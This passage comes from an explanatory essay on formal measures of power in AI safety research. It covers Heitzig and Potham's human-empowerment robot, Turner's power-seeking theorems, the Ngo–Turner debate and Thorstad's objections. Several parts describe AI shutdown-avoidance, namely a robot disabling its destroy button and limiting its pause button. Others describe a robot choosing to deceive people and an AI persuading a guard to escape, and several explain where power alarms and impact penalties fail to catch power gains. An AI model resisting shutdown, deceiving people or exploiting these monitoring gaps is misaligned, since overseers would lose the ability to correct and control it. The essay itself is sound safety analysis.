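A third model gives the robot control over two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Heitzig and Potham find that, for most settings, the robot disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves the pause button working. But in their numerical example, where a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without, the robot allows pausing only if it expects her to press the button on fewer than about one in eleven opportunities.

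All of these results follow from assumed models of people. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to follow helpful social norms and to share resources fairly evenly, but they do not analyze these expectations formally in the 2026 paper. They also warn that a robot might gain more power for itself than for the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in a small simulated grid where a locked door keeps a person from her goal. A robot isn't told the goal and learns by trial and error which actions increase her power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way, so the measure can produce helpful behaviour in a simple setting. But the experiment doesn't test whether the measure counts strategies that the person couldn't find, because she had no way of opening the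 door herself, as with the welded door in the locked-cell example.

Heitzig and Potham report no learning experiments in the 2026 paper. They announce a companion paper on estimating the measure in larger settings and testing it empirically, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

### When the model of people is wrong

The robot's own model of the world has to predict how people would behave. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could average over a range of possible values of β or estimate β from observations, and for the second option they cite research that classifies mental workload from brain recordings. With either method, the robot must still predict what people would do if they had goals that they don't have.

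A wrong estimate of β can matter a great deal, even when people know what every option does. In one of the small models, the robot chooses how many options to put on a menu, and each option achieves a different goal. More options let a person pursue more goals but make her more likely to pick the wrong one. The best number of options is about $(e^\beta-1)/(\zeta-1)$. The table shows the results for ζ = 2 when the robot's estimate of β is right and when it is wrong.

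| Robot's estimate of β | Person's actual β | Options offered | Chance she gets what she wants | Her actual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 3 | 7 | 19 | 98% | 4.2 bits |
| 7 | 3 | 1,096 | 1.8% | −1.5 bits |
| 7 | 7 | 1,096 | 50% | 8.1 bits |

If the robot overestimates how well she chooses, it calculates that it has given her 8.1 bits of power when she would be better off with a single option. Even when the estimate is right, she picks the wrong option about half the time. This result is strange because Heitzig and Potham say the measure will stop the robot from overwhelming people with choices.

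A robot that underestimates people can also reduce their control. In the button example, a robot that wrongly expected frequent presses would disable the pause button. In another example from the 2025 paper, a robot can offer a person a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. With the example's settings, the robot offers the pill only if it estimates that her chance of taking it at each opportunity is below about one in a million. Nobody could measure a person's behaviour that precisely by watching her.

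Joe Collman raised a similar difficulty about non-obstruction, but here the robot also acts on the result. If it looks for situations where people have a lot of power, it will tend to find those where its model overestimates their power. For example, if it models entering a code as six Boltzmann choices with β = 7, it will rate locking people in keypad cells as almost harmless. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of people, leading to "wishful thinking". They call for independent researchers to look for such failures.

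Even an accurate model of human error could give the robot a reason to cause errors. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each achieves her goal with probability 3/4. If only one does, she succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other person succeeds for certain. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. When their beliefs about each other are correct, only one cooperates. If the robot convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, because each expects this to raise her chance from 1/6 to 1/3. This raises their combined power, so the robot prefers to deceive them.

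Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's combined power. They suggest that penalizing differences between what people believe about each other and what they actually do might discourage it. This penalty would again rely on the robot's predictions of what people do, and the robot's actions can make those predictions come true. If the robot expects nobody to use the pause button and moves the button somewhere inconvenient, people will use it less, and the data will appear to confirm the robot's prediction.

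## What survives of theorems about optimal policies

The best-known results about POWER are theorems about what an agent should do for most of the goals it might have. AI safety researchers had long worried that a highly capable system would gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal, and the theorems formalized part of that worry. But the proofs are about optimal policies, which include every lucky guess at a code and every secret gesture that works. It isn't obvious that the conclusions also hold for agents that can't find them.

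### Most goals favour keeping options open

In the candy example, a very patient agent should eat the candy only if candy has a higher reward than both chocolate and a hug. If we start with any reward function for which this is true and swap the reward of candy with that of either chocolate or a hug, the agent should wait instead. Each reward function that favours eating the candy therefore has two rearrangements that favour waiting, and no other candy-favouring function shares either of them.

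Turner and colleagues generalise this argument. Suppose an agent must choose between two parts of an environment, and the larger part contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the smaller part into an option in the larger. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states make it optimal to enter the larger part as make it optimal to enter the smaller.

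One version of the theorem holds for every discount rate but requires the copy to match step by step. It doesn't apply to the candy graph, because the chocolate is one step further away than the candy. Another version covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. What happens on the way doesn't matter in this version, only where the agent could end up, so it applies to the candy graph.

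This second version is the one that applies to shutdown. Models often represent shutdown as a final state that the agent cannot leave. If the agent could instead settle in at least two other places, then for any reward function, most ways of rearranging its rewards among states make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, one move might run into a ghost while another keeps thousands of long-run possibilities open. Most reward functions favour the second move, though few resemble the game's real score.

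The theorem covers only where such an agent ends up, so a robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room may still walk through it. Keeping options open also does not always increase POWER, and Turner and colleagues give an example where seeking POWER is not optimal for most reward functions. Whether an action is optimal for most goals depends on how many goals it is best for, while POWER also depends on how much reward the agent can get under each goal.

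For the prisoner, the theorem is true but misleading. Suppose she must choose permanently between the keypad cell, which has ten final states, and the village, which has eight places to settle. If all 18 rewards are different, one of the cell's states has the highest reward in 10/18, or 56%, of the ways to assign them, so the optimal policy chooses the cell for most goals. But a prisoner who doesn't know the code has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. Ignoring that chance, she should choose the cell only if she would rather stay in it than live anywhere in the village. This is true in 1/9, or 11%, of the assignments, so for most goals she should choose the village.

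### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a broader objection in an online exchange with Turner, who had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents that pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. Ngo thought this depended on how the agent developed. A highly intelligent planner with no goals would probably develop such aims if it were trained on a random reward function, he argued, but a neural network that started out random would probably get stuck early in training and never form the idea of a goal.

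Turner agreed that the path of training matters and said he had been discussing optimal policies. Ngo answered that thinking about optimal policies was itself a mistake. The optimal policy for a human would be the arrangement of neurons that is best for having descendants. A person with that arrangement would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help us predict what people actually do.

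Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. He also thought it easier to start with optimal behaviour and add realism later. Ngo pointed out that the proofs don't cover the neural networks people actually use, and that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be "absurdly, impossibly complex". We can also make useful predictions without knowing the optimal policy. Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but was confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

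Turner compared his work to the physicist's spherical cow, a simplified model that you can improve by adding the differences that matter. Ngo replied that some simplified models reduce people's understanding, and that Turner hadn't shown his was one of the useful ones. He called an optimal policy that lists the best action for every state "a cheat sheet", which resembles skill at a task only in very simple cases. He compared it to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in a table.

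In the locked cell, a policy that types 482913 is like one line of a cheat sheet. It contains the code, which even a prisoner who is excellent at escaping from prisons wouldn't know.

### Obvious options and undiscoverable tricks

Turner accepted that some arguments about optimal policies go wrong in this way. Suppose the laws of physics would give godlike powers to anyone who performed a certain convoluted series of actions. For almost every goal, the optimal policy would then be to become a god immediately. Turner called it bad reasoning to conclude that real agents would do so, because being smart doesn't make an agent omniscient.

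Turner thought the argument about shutdown was different. An agent can achieve most goals better if it is still running. For a typical goal, we can usually think of some policy that does better than shutting down, so an agent more intelligent than us should be able to think of one too. Turner made the same kind of prediction about chess. He didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he was sure that Kasparov wouldn't let him checkmate him in two moves.

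Counting only the options an agent can find preserves the direction of the theorem but can weaken it. Suppose an agent can shut down or go to one of k other final states that it knows how to reach. If the states have distinct rewards, shutdown is best in one out of every k + 1 arrangements of those rewards. An agent that knows two alternatives should therefore avoid shutdown in 67% of arrangements, and one that knows a thousand should avoid it in 99.9%. A couple of obvious alternatives are enough for most goals to favour staying in operation, but nearly all goals favour it only when there are many accessible alternatives.

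Ngo ended the discussion with an objection that doesn't depend on whether options are obvious. The goals a network learns may be very different from the reward functions used to train it. For instance, neural networks might be good at learning to follow rules and bad at learning to pursue consequences. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then do well without seeking power. Turner agreed that this was an important consideration, but remained highly sceptical that the idealised theory made people reason worse.

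He later added a note conceding that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies, and that his own failure to listen was a serious error that had made his work much less influential. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about agents that plan with goals of their own, expressed in their own internal picture of the world. He no longer thinks they should be read as results about the optimal policies for a reward function.

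### Changing the goal instead of assuming the best policy

Much of the mathematics in theorems about optimal policies doesn't require optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a property called retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if changing its goal can redirect it from the first set to the second.

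Let θ be the setting that we change, such as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Let f(A|θ) be the probability that the agent chooses an outcome in set A under that setting, and f(B|θ) the same for set B. The decision rule is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ such that, for every θ,

$$f(A\mid\theta)>f(B\mid\theta)\;\Rightarrow\; f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)>f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

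Here φ·θ is the setting after the rearrangement. Different settings remain different when we rearrange them in the same way, so each setting that favours A can be matched with a different setting that favours B. At least as many settings therefore favour B as favour A. If there are n suitable rearrangements and their results never coincide, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

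In Turner and Tadepalli's example, Pac-Man can be caught by a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Being caught has the highest utility in two of these assignments, the middle utility in two and the lowest in two. The table gives the chance that Pac-Man survives under four decision rules.

| Utility of being caught | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
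|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |

The minimiser picks the outcome with the lowest utility. Like the models of human error, the Boltzmann chooser favours higher utilities exponentially, here with β = 1. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3. The first three rules favour survival in four of the six arrangements. The satisficer favours it in two and is evenly split in the other four, so it never favours being caught.

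Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of result for agents that draw several outcomes at random and choose the best. It also holds for quantilisers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options, if all options start out equally likely. More generally, it holds for any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. A rule that always picks the ghost isn't retargetable, because changing the goal doesn't change what it picks.

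The minimiser usually survives because two of the three outcomes require survival, so the worst outcome is usually one of those two. An agent that ignores utilities and picks one of the three at random also survives two times in three. Neither agent is trying to keep its options open, so we can infer little about motives from the result. The theorem is about how many settings lead an agent to the larger set, whatever its reason for going there.

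### Getting out of the first room

Under these rules, an agent chooses between outcomes, which it can do only if it knows how to bring them about. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. A Boltzmann chooser that picked from the ten final states of the keypad cell would usually pick one outside the cell, but the prisoner couldn't carry out that choice. Dropping the assumption of optimal choice therefore doesn't remove the lucky codes if the outcomes still include everything some policy could reach.

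The main example, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, is more helpful here. The player starts on a platform in the first room of a temple full of traps, then explores the temple and collects treasure such as keys and swords. Points are so rare that the game was notoriously hard for AI systems.

An agent might care only about which screen it sees after 1,000 steps. Leaving the first room makes vastly more screens possible, with other rooms, scores and collections of items. If the agent could bring about any of them, it would leave the room for most reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli show that the ratio of reward functions for which it leaves to those for which it stays is at least the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down.

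"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" then considers how well learning algorithms would do in the game Montezuma's Revenge if the reward at the end depended on which items the player had collected. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train a player that leaves the first room. No assignment of rewards to items changes this, so DQN isn't retargetable to the rest of the temple.

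A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If its player stays in the first room because a key is worth more than a sword, swapping their values makes the player go after the sword instead. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed to return to promising places, can explore far more widely, so Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be more retargetable still, though their argument about these algorithms is informal. They also suggest, in what they label as speculation, that retargetability is a large part of what makes an algorithm impressive.

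This approach gives the right answer for the prisoner because its result depends on whether she knows the code. If she doesn't, the cell itself is the only place she can be sure of reaching by choosing the cell, while choosing the village lets her reach eight places. Her decisions are retargetable from the cell to the village in eight ways, so she chooses the village for at least eight times as many arrangements, again ignoring lucky guesses. If she learns the code, she can reach ten places through the cell, which is more than the village offers, and most goals favour the cell.

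An agent's behaviour also depends on what its goals are about. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If an agent cares only about the immediate reward for each move, at least four times as many reward functions lead it to choose another move as lead it to climb down. The same is true of a simple learning algorithm that tries the moves and then repeats the one that seems best. If the player dies unless it climbs down, most goals about moves lead to death, while most goals about later screens lead to survival. To predict whether the agent will survive, we therefore need to know which kind of goal it has.

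### What counting goals leaves out

Turner expressed reservations about the 2022 paper when he announced it. He called its theory beautiful and thought it had a chance of applying to realistic agents, unlike the earlier paper on optimal policies. But he considered the usual worries about utility maximisation subtly misguided and feared that sharing the result would make things worse. He also said that the earlier paper strongly made the mistake of treating reward as what a trained agent tries to get, and that the 2022 paper did so to a lesser degree.

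In a footnote to their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli explain that rewards change a network's internal settings during training, and so change how it behaves in new situations, but don't guarantee that it will pursue reward outside the training environment. They speculate that different rewards would still produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If they are wrong, we may learn little about the goals agents end up with by counting reward functions.

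The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this speculation needs a detailed argument of its own. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he raises five objections to using such theorems as evidence that AI could permanently disempower humanity. One is that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with forms of learning too simple to capture human thought. Another is that the theorems leave out moral understanding and motivation.

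Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concentrates on three objections. He distinguishes between the claims that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to cause a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

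Thorstad argues that the theorems support the wrong step. A tendency to avoid shutdown would make an AI system harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but neither that tendency nor a preference for keeping options open shows that it would try. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

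A second objection is that the theorem's result depends on how we describe shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything else, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Then either designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state. In the second case, we can't learn much by counting states.

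This resembles the problem of splitting one chocolate state into ten brands, and retargetability doesn't solve it. An agent whose choices depend only on expected utilities would also be retargetable towards Dreamland if we counted each state there as a separate outcome. The objection shows that the result depends on which differences between outcomes the agent cares about, which we have to find out before counting. It doesn't show that agents would be happy to shut down.

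Thorstad's third objection is that rearranging an agent's values doesn't tell us how it will behave. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. A shutdown-seeking agent's values could likewise be the reliable result of its training rather than chance.

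The reply has to be that training could easily have given the agent other values. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. How hard it is depends on how training works, which their model doesn't include.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up research. He takes such answers as signs that language models understand more about morality than simple learning agents do. But an answer to a hypothetical is weak evidence of what a system would do while carrying out a long task.

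Thorstad's objections concern what agents want, so they would apply even if agents could find every policy, whereas Ngo's comparison with a cheat sheet concerns what agents can do. Retargetability helps with the problem Ngo raises when the list of outcomes includes only those an agent can bring about, but it doesn't supply the missing account of which goals agents will have.

### When an overestimate is safe

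When we want to measure power rather than predict behaviour, whether an overestimate matters depends on whose power it is. Optimal value is an upper limit, so it can be a cautious estimate of an AI system's power. Engineers who rely on it may guard against an escape that the system could never have found, but that is usually a less serious mistake than overlooking one it could find.

Overestimating people's power in the same way is dangerous because it hides when they lose power. The table compares an AI system that finds the keypad code to its own cell with a person who loses her freedom.

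| Event | POWER before and after | Average result before and after |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system in a keypad cell finds the code | 0.91, then 0.91 | 0.50, then 0.91 |
| Someone locks a free person in a keypad cell | 0.91, then 0.91 | 0.91, then 0.50 |

POWER does not reflect the change of 0.41 in either row. The estimate for the AI system is too high at first, so it errs on the side of caution. But an alarm that went off whenever POWER increased would not go off when the system found the code. An alarm set to go off at 0.9 would have been ringing since the system was installed, and the operators would probably have started ignoring it.

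Optimal value can be a safe estimate of how much power a system has and still be a poor estimate of how much it has just gained, because the difference between two upper limits isn't an upper limit on the difference. TurnTrout's exchange with Rob Miles about the agent in a box concerned the gain in power.

Even an estimate of how much power a system has can be too low if the model leaves out something the system can do. Suppose the engineers forget that an AI system can talk to its guard. In their model the system has no way to get the door open, and its POWER is 0.50, although it may be able to persuade the guard to open it. Adding every sentence the system could say to the model would fix this, but POWER would then be high for nearly every system, and the engineers couldn't tell which ones to worry about.

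A cautious estimate of what people can do should err on the low side. One way to get such an estimate is to count only policies they have shown they can find and carry out. If a person has left the building by the front door every day for a year, what she can achieve that way is a lower limit on her ability, as long as the door still works. She may know other ways out, but omitting them can't make us overestimate her ability. If we compared an AI system's upper limit with people's lower limit, we would tend to overstate the system's advantage rather than miss it.

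### Penalising an AI for gaining power

The direction of error also matters if we want an AI system to limit its own power. Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that change how well an agent could pursue other goals. If we calculate the penalty by assuming a perfect maximiser, the agent incurs no penalty for finding the code, because a perfect maximiser would have typed the right code anyway.

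The reader of TurnTrout's talk who worried about self-reference suggested using what the agent expects it would achieve itself. Combined with the comparison in attainable utility preservation, the penalty for an action a would be

$$\text{penalty}(a)=\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\big|\hat V_R(\text{after }a)-\hat V_R(\text{after doing nothing})\big|\Big],$$

where $\hat V_R$ is how well the agent expects it would do from then on if somebody gave it goal R.

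Suppose an AI system is in the keypad cell. A sheet of paper with the code on it is on the table, and a cleaner is about to take it away. The system expects an average result of 0.91 if it reads the sheet and 0.50 if it does nothing, so the new penalty for reading is 0.41. The version with a perfect maximiser gives a penalty of 0 because it uses optimal value, which does not detect this gain in power.

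It detects less if nobody is going to take the sheet away. The system might then expect that it would read the sheet a minute later if it had almost any other goal. Doing nothing now would also leave it with about 0.91, so reading the sheet would be penalized very little. After reading it, the system would have the code, and no later comparison would count that as a gain.

The penalty also relies on the system's own estimate of its power, which can be too low, unlike an estimate based on optimal policies. Suppose the system obtains the wiring diagram of a guard's brain. It expects to need a year to work out the right gestures but would in fact need a minute. Its real power rises from 0.50 to 0.91 while its own estimate hardly changes, so it receives almost no penalty. Training could make this worse, because a system that underestimates what it could do with new information gets a smaller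 penalty and so a higher reward.
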